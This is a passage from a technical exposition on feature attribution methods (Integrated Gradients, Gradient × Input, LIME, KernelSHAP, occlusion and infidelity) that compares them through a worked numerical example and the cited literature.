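Gradient × Input comes from the same fit with α drawn between $a$ and 1, as $a$ rises to 1. In the running example the attribution is (8, 4) for $a = 0$, (14, 7) for $a = 0.5$ and about (21.7, 10.8) for $a = 0.9$, and it approaches (24, 12). For any $a$, the attributions sum to

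$$\frac{f(x_0) - f(a x_0)}{1 - a}.$$

In the limit, this is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input scales. With a total of 36, raising both features by 1% raises the output by about 0.36.

Narrowing the range of α is different from moving the baseline toward the input, although both use the same points. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, note that moving the baseline a fraction $s$ of the way to the input leaves only $1 - s$ of the original distance. Integrated Gradients multiplies by that distance, so its attributions shrink to zero as the baseline approaches the input. With the baseline at (1, 1.5), the attributions are (7, 3.5), half of the (14, 7) above.

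*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that Gradient × Input is complete for ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants a network adds inside its units. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor and leaves the slopes unchanged. For example, $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 at (2, 3), and Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input both give (4, −3). Sarpong and Commey's statement that Gradient × Input is complete only for linear models is therefore too strong.

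In the running example, the two methods differ by a factor of 3 for both features, so they give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when one feature's effect levels off. For $\min(x_1, 1) + 0.1x_2$ at (2, 3), Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0.3) and Gradient × Input gives (0, 0.3).

### Choosing the baseline

The table of eight methods fixes the baseline at zero, but the fit extends to any baseline $x'$. Each perturbation becomes $x' + \xi \odot (x_0 - x')$, again with one draw of $\xi$ shared by all features. The slopes then include the factor $x_0 - x'$, their average gives the general definition of Integrated Gradients, and the surrogate's constant becomes $f(x')$.

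Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. Several baselines can meet this condition and still give different attributions. The running example outputs 0 at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 0), which give attributions of (8, 4), (12, 0) and (0, 12). Sundararajan and colleagues also ask that the baseline carry no signal. A photograph of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that its elephant score is zero, would meet the first condition, but the attributions would then partly describe the microscope.

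A feature that already has its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, because $x_0 - x'$ is zero for that feature. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution, even in a picture of a black cat. With a baseline of zero bankruptcies, the attribution cannot show that an applicant's clean record helped them. Preprocessing can also change the meaning of zero. Han and colleagues rescaled their features to run from 0 to 1, so zero stood for the lowest value of each feature. If they had only subtracted the mean, zero would have stood for the average.

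*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that an explicit baseline makes it clear what the input is being compared with. For a loan decision, the useful comparison may be with a borderline applicant. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues argue for this kind of baseline in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025). They search for points on the boundary between a classifier's classes and pick one for each input, though they tested the procedure only on synthetic data.

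On real images, the choice of baseline can matter as much as the method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet images. Its score is higher when restoring a heat map's top pixels raises the prediction and removing them lowers it. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's new method, which follows a different path, scored 0.345 with the black baseline, more than twice as high as Integrated Gradients, but 0.314 with the blurred one, only slightly higher. Much of its advantage therefore came from Integrated Gradients' weak result with the black baseline.

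Another option is to use several baselines instead of one. Expected Gradients, one of the remedies reviewed in *FRInGe* (2026), averages Integrated Gradients over baselines usually drawn from the data. This is also a gradient-matching fit, over the lines from each baseline to the input. Its attributions sum to the prediction minus the average output over the baselines, so the loan applicant is compared with applicants in general.

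### A line that leaves the data

Points between two realistic inputs can be unrealistic. A genotype records zero, one or two copies of a gene variant at each position, so most points on a line between two people's genotypes have fractional copy counts, which no person can have. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that averaging over real baselines doesn't fix this. Rounding each count to a valid value doesn't fix it either, because the resulting combination may still be one that nobody has.

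Integrated Gradients can work poorly on language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) scaled a text's word vectors from zero up to their actual values. Near zero, the slopes were large and overwhelmingly concentrated on the earliest words, whatever their meaning, so they dominated the average. To compare methods, the paper replaced the highest-ranked words with padding and measured how far the probability of the correct next word fell, with a higher score meaning a larger fall. On narrative passages with LLaMA-3.2 3B, Gradient × Input scored 1.32 and Integrated Gradients 0.77. On four Qwen and Gemma models, the two nearly tied. The paper concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for language models, but in this test it clearly did worse than Gradient × Input only on the LLaMA models.

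The original argument for Integrated Gradients also relied on large slopes near the baseline. In the photograph of the camera, the slopes at low brightness were largest on the camera, and the 2016 paper treated them as the main drivers of the score. Before trusting the average, it is therefore worth plotting the slopes at several values of α to see whether those near the baseline reflect the input's content or only its layout.

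One response is to keep the line but give less weight to the part near the baseline. Kamalov and colleagues average Integrated Gradients over baselines spread evenly along the line, and prove that this amounts to weighting the slope at each point by α. The running example then gives (6, 3). These sum to 9, which is not the change in the model's output, because only a uniform weight guarantees completeness for every model. They also prove that the weighting cuts the variance due to noisy slopes to a third, but it shrinks the attributions too. For a linear model the attributions fall to half, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows relative to the attributions.

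Another response is to take a different path. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives complete attributions, but the path determines how they divide the total. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four replacements in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. One shows that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies completeness and three other conditions. The case for the straight line therefore depends on accepting those conditions, none of which requires the path to stay near the data.

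The most extreme alternative paths change one feature at a time. Going from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (2, 3) attributes all 12 to $x_2$, since the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ changes. Changing $x_2$ first attributes all 12 to $x_1$. Averaging the two results gives (6, 6), the Shapley values that KernelSHAP returns. Computing them requires only the outputs at the four corners of the box.

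## Switching features off: occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP

Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP switch features off instead of shrinking them. In the running example, a mask $\xi$ turns (2, 3) into one of four corners: (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 3) or (0, 0). The function outputs 12 at the first corner and 0 at the others, so its output is $12\,\xi_1\xi_2$. All three methods fit a linear function of the mask to these outputs. Occlusion returns (12, 12), and KernelSHAP returns (6, 6). LIME, fitted with a constant term, returns anything from (6, 6) to nearly (12, 12), depending on a width the user sets.

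### From a mask to an input

What replaces a removed feature depends on the kind of data.

For images, LIME's software divides the picture into superpixels and, by default, removes a superpixel by filling it with its own average color. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) point out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that a superpixel already close to one color, such as a patch of clear sky, can therefore get an attribution near zero even if the model relies on it. Black pixels have the same problem when the baseline is black.

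For text, each distinct word is a feature, and removing it deletes every occurrence, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which studies a model that reads words in sequence, instead replaces the word with a token that stands for unknown words. Deletion can also change the weights of the remaining words, because many text classifiers receive a vector of word weights scaled to Euclidean length 1. If a document has only two distinct words, equally weighted, each has a weight of about 0.71, and deleting one raises the other to 1. The formula $x_0 \odot \xi$ therefore describes which words remain but not the numbers the model receives.

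For tables, LIME samples feature values from bins by default instead of using a baseline. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes how it divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, that hold equal shares of the data. For each perturbation, LIME picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from that bin. The mask has a one where the bin matches the input's bin and a zero elsewhere. An attribution for income therefore compares incomes in the applicant's quarter of the data with those in the other three quarters. Two applicants who share every bin get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different outputs. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning also breaks the obvious link to the model's gradient. The framework's entry for LIME doesn't cover this default.

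Masking cannot explain every behavior of a model. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no set of superpixels accounts for the label.

### Occlusion removes one feature at a time

Occlusion began as a check on whether image classifiers recognize an object or only its surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a gray square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead if a ball in the same picture was left uncovered.

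To write occlusion as a fit, let $\xi$ contain a single 1, which marks the feature to remove. The loss compares the surrogate with the drop in output:

$$\ell = \big(f(x_0) - f(x_0 \odot (1-\xi)) - w\cdot\xi\big)^2.$$

When $\xi$ marks feature $i$, $w\cdot\xi$ equals $w_i$, so the best $w_i$ is the drop in output from removing feature $i$. In the running example, removing either feature takes the output from 12 to 0, so the attributions are (12, 12).

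The proof by Han and colleagues uses this version. Their table instead gives the perturbation as $x_0 \odot \xi$, which keeps the marked feature and removes all the others. With squared error on the output, that fit returns (0, 0) here, because neither feature produces any output alone. The difference matters whenever features interact, so implementations should follow the proof.

The proof's loss is also unusual because it fits a difference in outputs. It becomes ordinary squared error if the surrogate is defined as $f(x_0)$ minus the weights of the removed features, so that it equals $f(x_0)$ at the unmasked input. In the running example, this surrogate correctly gives 12 with both features present and 0 with either one missing, but with both missing it gives −12 where the function gives 0. Occlusion never removes both features together, so the fit doesn't include this error. Each of occlusion's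 masks has its own weight, so the fit has zero error for every model, and a low error is not evidence that the model is close to linear.

### LIME's kernel sets how often a feature disappears

LIME removes several features at once. In its simplest form it draws masks uniformly, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each feature, and then gives more weight to masks that stay closer to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues use the exponential kernel

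$$\pi(\xi) = \exp\!\big(-D^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance from the unmasked input and $\sigma$ is the width.

Weighting the masks gives the same fit as drawing them from a different distribution. If $\ell(\xi)$ is the squared error on one mask and there are $d$ features, then

$$\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{\xi} \pi(\xi)\,\ell(\xi) = Z \sum_{\xi} q(\xi)\,\ell(\xi), \qquad q(\xi) = \frac{\pi(\xi)}{\sum_{\xi'}\pi(\xi')}.$$

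The constant $Z$ is the average weight. It doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the same surrogate minimizes both sides, and $q$ is the framework's neighborhood. If the fit includes a penalty on large surrogate coefficients, the penalty must also be divided by $Z$.

For one choice of distance, $q$ is very simple. The squared Euclidean distance between a mask and the all-ones mask is the number of removed features. The kernel is then a product with one factor per feature, 1 if the mask keeps the feature and $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ if it removes it. A product of this kind means that the features are independent. Tan and colleagues use this to show that LIME keeps each feature with probability

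$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

The features would not be independent without the square in the kernel, which Han and colleagues omit in their appendix.

The fit is now easy to solve. With independent features, the slope is again a covariance divided by a variance, as in C-LIME, and it simplifies to

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } i \text{ kept}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{feature } i \text{ removed}].$$

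LIME's attribution is thus the average drop in the model's output from removing a feature while the other features are randomly present or absent. In the running example, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 12 if $x_2$ is present, which happens with probability $p$, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The attribution is therefore $12p$ for each feature.

A very wide kernel gives $p = 1/2$, which makes every subset of the other features equally likely. The attribution is then (6, 6), which is the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. A very narrow kernel brings $p$ close to 1, so the other features are almost always present and LIME approaches occlusion's (12, 12). Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) identify the same two limits for the default kernel in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*.

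### Why the constant matters

The result $12p$ assumes that the surrogate includes a constant, or intercept. Ribeiro and colleagues write theirs without one, as do Han and colleagues in their table of methods, but the software fits one. Without the constant, the surrogate has to output 0 when every feature is missing, and the attribution becomes $12p/(1+p)$:

| Width σ | Probability p of keeping a feature | Attribution per feature, with constant | Attribution per feature, without constant |
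|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 8.77 | 5.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 11.78 | 5.95 |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | Near 12 | Near 6 |

Without a constant, narrowing the kernel makes the attributions approach occlusion's values, all shifted by the same amount so that they add up to the prediction. Here, the shift changes (12, 12) to (6, 6).

Omitting the constant has a mild effect in the running example because the function outputs 0 at the baseline. Adding 100 to every output does not change how the features affect the function. The attribution at $p = 1/2$ stays at (6, 6) if the fit includes a constant, but otherwise changes from (4, 4) to about (70.7, 70.7), because the weights now have to account for the 100. A fit without a constant is safe only if one first subtracts the baseline output, and even then it gives a different answer from a fit with one.

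### What LIME's default width amounts to

The default kernel in LIME's image software doesn't count removed features. It uses cosine distance, which depends on the fraction of features removed. Garreau and Mardaoui give the weight for a fraction $t$ as

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25.$$

A mask that removes half the superpixels still gets a weight of about 0.50, while one that removes all of them gets about 0.0003. With many features, nearly all uniform masks remove about half, so their weights hardly differ. For an image with 72 superpixels, like one that Garreau and Mardaoui use, the kernel is roughly equivalent to keeping each superpixel with probability 0.51. With only two features, the same default width acts like occlusion, because only the empty mask has a negligible weight and the fit passes almost exactly through the other three corners.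 The running example then gives about (11.99, 11.99).

Changing the distance changes the neighborhood even more. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance for their image experiments and kept the width at 0.25. By their formula, the chance of removing a given superpixel is then about one in nine million. LIME still draws its masks uniformly, so almost all of them have negligible weight, which causes the instability that Tan and colleagues report.

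Lin and colleagues also conclude that LIME's defaults are close to the Banzhaf value, after measuring almost no difference between the two with 10 to 25 features. This is weak evidence, because their measure adds up squared differences between the coefficients that each method applies to the model's outputs, and those coefficients are tiny. With 20 features, the Banzhaf coefficients have a total size of only about 0.009 on the same scale. The calculation for 72 superpixels is better evidence, as is an experiment by Garreau and Mardaoui with a model that detects a fixed shape. When the shape was spread over $k$ superpixels, LIME gave each about $1/2^{k-1}$, as expected if a fair coin decides whether each superpixel is kept.

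The width can determine an attribution's sign. When Mardaoui and Garreau explain one text prediction, the word "came" counts against it at a width $\nu$ of about 0.1 and in favor of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

LIME for text also draws its masks differently. It first picks how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks the words. In a document of 20 distinct words, a mask that removes only one particular word comes up once in 400 draws, compared with about once in a million if a fair coin decided whether to remove each word. The proof by Han and colleagues assumes fair coins. Multiplying the kernel by the actual sampling probabilities corrects for this, but the features are then no longer independent and $12p$ doesn't apply.

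### KernelSHAP fixes both ends

KernelSHAP starts from the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. If $F$ is the set of $d$ features and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. The running example has two orders, and averaging each feature's contribution over them gives (6, 6), as before.

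In the regression that Lundberg and Lee devised to compute these values, a mask that keeps $k$ of the $d$ features gets the weight

$$\pi(\xi) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

This is the Shapley kernel. Unlike LIME's kernel, it gives masks that keep very few features as much weight as masks that keep nearly all of them. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five.

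For the empty mask and the full mask, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. These two weights are essential to the method. The finite weights in the running example cover only (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the output is 0, so a surrogate with no constant returns (0, 0) and misses the prediction entirely. An infinite weight leaves no room for error, so the surrogate must match the model at both ends:

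$$b = f(\text{baseline}), \qquad b + \sum_i w_i = f(x_0).$$

In the running example, the constraints are $b = 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 12$. With the two finite weights, the regression then minimizes $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ under these constraints, which gives (6, 6). Lundberg and Lee recommend using the constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. Replacing the constraint on the full mask with a large finite weight gives nearly the same result. With a weight of 100 and no constant, the fit returns about (5.99, 5.99).

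Han and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as a fit over masks drawn from the Shapley kernel. Masks can't literally be drawn from this kernel, because it gives infinite weight to the masks that keep all features or none, so its weights can't be turned into probabilities. KernelSHAP instead minimizes the weighted squared error over the other masks, while requiring the linear approximation to match the model exactly on those two.

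The second constraint is completeness. Lundberg and Lee list it among three properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. Another is that a feature already missing from the input gets zero attribution. The third, consistency, means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its attribution doesn't fall. The result assumes that the method for turning a mask into an input is already fixed, so it doesn't help choose a baseline.

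### When the three methods disagree

For the linear model $4x_1 + 3x_2$ at (2, 3), occlusion, LIME with a constant term and KernelSHAP all return (8, 9). The three methods also give the same attributions for any sum of single-feature functions, even nonlinear ones, because removing a feature then changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present. Their attributions therefore differ only when features interact.

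Two simple kinds of interaction show how. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all of certain features are present, or if any one of them is, and 0 otherwise. Each of those features then gets:

| Model outputs 1 if the input has | Occlusion | LIME with p = 1/2 | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 features | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All of 5 features | 1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Either of 2 features | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
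| Any of 5 features | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive rating, occlusion gives both words zero. Deleting either word alone would leave the rating unchanged, but the zeros misleadingly suggest that the rating depends on neither. LIME has a different weakness. When an output depends on five features jointly, a random mask rarely leaves four of them in the state where the fifth matters, so all five attributions are small and add up to only 0.31.

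KernelSHAP lies between these cases for a precise reason. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) interprets the Shapley value as a center of mass of weighted Banzhaf values, which are LIME's answers, with a constant, at different values of $p$. Averaging those answers over all $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. In the running example,

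$$\int_0^1 12p\,dp = 6.$$

At $p = 0$, a feature's attribution is how much the prediction rises when that feature is added alone, and at $p = 1$ it is how much the prediction drops when the feature is removed from the full input. KernelSHAP weights all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally. This is a reasonable choice for dividing a prediction among the features when there is no reason to prefer a particular $p$. Occlusion is the better choice for measuring the effect of a specific deletion.

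Garreau and Mardaoui also found that LIME's attributions for images were similar to Integrated Gradients summed over each superpixel, if the model was smooth enough. The two are equal for a linear model with the same baseline. In the running example, LIME gives (6, 6) at $p = 1/2$ and Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4). They differ because LIME's masks reach only the corners of the box, while Integrated Gradients also uses the inside, where $x_1$ acts through its square.

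### Corners are far from the input

The corner nearest to (2, 3) is (0, 3), which is 2 units away. A narrower kernel makes this corner less frequent but does not move it closer. If $d$ features have similar sizes and each is removed with probability 1/2, the distance from the input is about $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, times the input's length. Tan and colleagues measured a ratio of about 0.7 on ImageNet photographs.

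Every method in this section therefore gives $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ the same attribution, because the two functions have the same outputs at all four corners. At (2, 3), however, the gradient of the first is (6, 4) and that of the second is (12, 4). Masking cannot reveal that a small increase in $x_1$ at this point raises the second function twice as much as the first.

The corners also lie on only one side of the input, toward the baseline, so moving the baseline moves the whole neighborhood. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with six replacements for removed superpixels (five solid colors and the superpixel's own average). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the explanations' agreement on the most important superpixel stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 masks.

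This is less of a problem when the input is still realistic without the feature, as a document usually is without a particular word. By removing words from posts, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a real fault in a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

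### Masked inputs that resemble no real data

For most other data, replacing a removed feature can produce an input that never occurs. Lin and colleagues compare three replacement rules: use a fixed baseline, average the output over values from the whole dataset (the marginal distribution), or average only over values that occur with the remaining features (the conditional distribution).

Suppose the running example's dataset has three rows, (0, 3), (2, 3) and (4, 1), and we remove $x_1$ from (2, 3):

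| Replacement for $x_1$ | Output without $x_1$ | Occlusion's attribution for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Average value, 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Every value in the data: 0, 2, 4 | 20 | −8 |
| Values that occur with $x_2 = 3$: 0, 2 | 6 | 6 |

The negative attribution comes from the input (4, 3), where the function outputs 48, but no row combines those two values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional rule. They reach the marginal rule by assuming features are independent, and the average value by also assuming the model is linear. A baseline of zero, as in the table of eight methods, is a further simplification.

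Unrealistic inputs also make it possible to hide a lending model's use of a protected attribute. The model can use the attribute for real applicants but switch to harmless features whenever an input looks artificial. LIME and SHAP query it mostly with artificial inputs, so they give the attribute little credit. Lin and colleagues prove a bound that explains why this works. For occlusion, Shapley values and Banzhaf values, the attributions of two models with $d$ features differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times the largest gap between the models' outputs. The baseline and marginal rules take this gap over all possible inputs, including the artificial ones where the lending model switches features. The conditional rule takes it over realistic inputs only, so two models that agree on real applicants must get the same attributions.

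But the conditional rule also has drawbacks. Lin and colleagues note that the conditional distribution is harder to estimate, and that attributions can change abruptly between similar inputs if this distribution does. The rule can also credit features that the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, and $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. If both equal 2 and their average is 0, the conditional Shapley values are (1, 1), because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The marginal rule gives (2, 0). The marginal values are the right ones for auditing what a model computes, while the conditional values describe what each feature reveals about the prediction.

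For images, a generative model can fill in the removed regions. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) changes only this step of LIME, replacing the gray fill with generated content. The samples look more natural, but the attribution now depends on a second model. If that model redraws the missing object from its surroundings, removing the object appears to have no effect.

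Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, reject synthetic inputs and count an attribution as valid only if it comes from unmodified data. DLIME, an older method, meets this standard by fitting its linear model to a cluster of real observations near the input. Their own method, DFAX, scores each feature without a surrogate model. It estimates how common the input's value is among observations that the classifier puts in the same class as the input, then subtracts how common it is among the rest. They report that DFAX outperformed existing methods on ten datasets.

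DFAX never runs the model on a changed input, though, so it can't show how the model would respond to a change. It also examines one feature at a time. If a classifier outputs 1 exactly when two evenly distributed binary features differ, each feature's values are equally common in both classes, so DFAX gives both features a score of zero even though together they determine the output. Li and Ting accept that LIME and sampled Shapley values describe something different, the model's behavior over the whole input space, but they consider that less useful in practice.

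Some objections would remain even if the inputs were realistic. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) find that Shapley values and LIME credit features that play no part in a prediction, even with independent features and exact computation. Suppose a lending model uses income for salaried applicants and business revenue for the self-employed. Revenue is irrelevant for a salaried applicant, but when a mask removes the employment type, the replacement value is sometimes "self-employed". The model then uses revenue, so revenue gets some credit.

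Whether this is an error depends on the neighborhood we want to explain. The explanation should include revenue if the applicant's employment type could have been different, but if employment type is fixed, the mask should never remove it. Amoukou and Brunel instead group real observations for which the same features matter and measure how much worse predictions become in each group without a given feature. This avoids crediting features in the unused branch, but it requires training a new model without each feature, so it measures how useful the feature is for prediction rather than how the original model used it.

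## Choosing the loss and designing a new fit

Squared error and gradient matching can give different attributions even on the same perturbations. With the neighborhood fixed, limits on the surrogate also matter. Researchers have built new methods by varying the loss and these limits.

### Two losses on one neighborhood

Take $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 0$, with noise $\xi$ uniform on (−1, 1). Under gradient matching, the best slope is the model's average slope:

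$$\mathbb{E}[3\xi^2] = 1.$$

Under squared error, it is the covariance of noise and output divided by the variance of the noise:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\xi \cdot \xi^3]}{\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]} = \frac{1/5}{1/3} = 0.6.$$

Each line has the lower error under the loss used to fit it. The line with slope 0.6 has a mean squared error in output of about 0.023, compared with 0.076 for the line with slope 1. Their mean squared errors in slope are 0.96 and 0.80, respectively.

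Both answers are averages of the model's slope over the interval, but with different weights. Gradient matching weights all points equally. Squared error gives the slope at a point $t$ a weight proportional to $1 - t^2$, which falls to zero at the edges. The weight falls because the slope at $t$ affects the regression only through pairs of perturbations on opposite sides of $t$, and few pairs straddle a point near the edge. Since $x^3$ is steepest at the edges, squared error returns the lower slope.

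With Gaussian noise the two weightings coincide, which is Stein's lemma again. With Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, squared error puts more weight on distant slopes than gradient matching does:

| Noise, with variance 1/3 | Slope from gradient matching | Slope from squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 1 |
| Laplace | 1 | 2 |

The agreement between SmoothGrad and C-LIME therefore depends on the noise being Gaussian. Tan and colleagues propose variants of LIME with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, all fitted by squared error. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, only the Gaussian variant returns the model's gradient averaged over the noise that the variant uses.

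### What each loss leaves out

Gradient matching came from generative modeling, where researchers call it score matching. Because it compares only slopes, it can give a bad explanation a loss of zero when the model's output jumps. For the earlier model with an income threshold, a surrogate that gives income zero weight has a loss of zero, even though the model's output depends on income. Han and colleagues prove that a loss of zero means the surrogate and the model agree up to a constant, but their proof recovers the outputs by integrating the slopes, and that step fails at a jump.

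The constant must still be chosen separately. Han and colleagues set it to the model's output at zero, which is right if the model is linear but can be badly wrong for a curved model under additive noise. In the running example, the gradient at (2, 3) is (12, 4) and $f(0, 0) = 0$, so the surrogate becomes $12x_1 + 4x_2$. At (2, 3), the surrogate outputs 36, while the model outputs 12. Setting the constant to −24 makes them match there. The weights are the same either way, so the choice matters only to someone who wants to predict outputs with the surrogate.

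The size of the error also means something different under each loss. For $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$, the rippled function from the discussion of SmoothGrad, both losses give a slope of about 1 once the noise covers several ripples. The mean squared error in output is then about 0.005, which suggests an excellent fit, but the gradient-matching loss is about 50 because the slope at any single point is usually far from 1. The output error is more useful for judging how well the fit predicts the model's output, and the gradient-matching loss is more useful when the concern is the effect of tiny changes.

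### Infidelity, an earlier formula for many methods

Three years before the eight-method account, Yeh and colleagues derived several attribution methods from squared error alone. Their measure, infidelity, checks whether an attribution predicts drops in output. Let $I$ be a random vector that one subtracts from the input, and let $\phi$ be the attribution, in output per unit of feature. The infidelity of $\phi$ is

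$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi - (f(x_0) - f(x_0 - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

This is a least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best attribution,

$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x_0) - f(x_0 - I))\big],$$

provided the perturbations vary enough for the inverse to exist. Yeh and colleagues write the drop in output as $I$ times the average gradient on the line from $x_0 - I$ to $x_0$. They then describe $\phi^*$ as a combination of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. But as they note, any other complete attribution along that line gives the same answer, since only its total enters the formula.

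Infidelity is also a local function approximation, with the extra condition that the surrogate must match the model at $x_0$, the point being explained. The surrogate is $g(x_0 - I) = f(x_0) - I\cdot\phi$, which equals $f(x_0)$ when $I$ is zero, whereas an ordinary regression need not match the model there.

In the running example, suppose we remove each feature independently with probability 1/2. LIME with a free constant gives (6, 6), and its surrogate outputs 9 at the input, where the model outputs 12. Infidelity gives (8, 8) after multiplication by the feature values, and its surrogate outputs 12 at the input. Requiring the surrogate to match the model there raises the mean squared error over the four corners from 9 to 12.

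Different choices of $I$ give different methods:

| Perturbation I at (2, 3) | Best φ | φ times feature values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny step along one feature | (12, 4) | (24, 12) | φ is the gradient |
| (2, 0) or (0, 3) | (6, 4) | (12, 12) | Occlusion |
| Subsets of features, with Shapley weights | (3, 2) | (6, 6) | Shapley values |
| Always (2, 3) | Any with 2φ₁ + 3φ₂ = 12 | Any pair that sums to 12 | Completeness only |

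As in KernelSHAP, the attributions in the Shapley row must sum exactly to the drop from removing every feature. Without this constraint, the finite weights alone would give (12, 12) in the running example, the same as occlusion.

### Why squared error does not single out Integrated Gradients

In the last row of the table, a single perturbation to the baseline determines only the sum of the attributions, a limitation already discussed for Integrated Gradients.

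Sampling the whole line between the baseline and the input still doesn't show how to divide the total, because squared error determines only the sum. The fit also loses completeness. If $I = \alpha(2, 3)$ with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1, the best sum is 16.2 instead of 12, because the surrogate is fitted to a curve along the entire line and no longer has to match it at the far end.

When the inverse doesn't exist, Yeh and colleagues suggest a pseudo-inverse, which picks the shortest $\phi$ among those that minimize the loss. The resulting answer is unique but not meaningful. With the single perturbation (2, 3), it gives attributions of about (3.69, 8.31), in proportion to $2^2$ and $3^2$. Any model whose output rises by 12 between the baseline and the input would get the same split, including one that ignores $x_2$. Measuring $x_1$ in different units would also change the split.

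To obtain Integrated Gradients from a fit, the loss therefore has to compare the slopes of the surrogate and the model feature by feature. Han and colleagues' main addition in 2022 was this loss, called gradient matching. Yeh and colleagues had mentioned that other losses were possible but developed only squared error. With gradient matching, Han and colleagues' framework covers Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, and it also allows nonlinear surrogates.

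A year later, Tan and colleagues dropped the requirement that LIME violates, that the model and the surrogate take the same kind of input. Their framework, GLIME, minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[\pi(z')\,\ell(f(z), g(z'))\big] + \lambda R(g),$$

where $z'$ is a perturbation in whatever features the surrogate uses, and $z$ is the corresponding input to the model. The features could be superpixels, or the internal features of an image network. The function $\pi$ weights the perturbations, and $R$ penalizes complicated surrogates. This makes LIME an ordinary case. It also covers ALIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input but judges closeness by the output of a separately trained neural network.

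GLIME's loss compares outputs, however, so gradient matching falls outside it. None of the three formulas contains the other two:

| | Infidelity (2019) | Local function approximation (2022) | GLIME (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Linear, passes through the prediction | Any simple model with the same inputs as f | Any simple model of chosen features |
| Loss | Squared error on drops in output | Squared error, gradient matching or another valid loss | Any loss on outputs |
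| Penalty on complexity | None | Possible, but breaks the condition on losses | Included |
| Integrated Gradients | Completeness only | Yes | No |

### New neighborhoods: noisy baselines and squares

Designing a new method in this framework requires choosing a surrogate, noise, operation and loss, and these choices constrain one another. For instance, masks take only the values 0 and 1, so they rule out gradient matching. The number of weights also limits how simple the perturbations can be.

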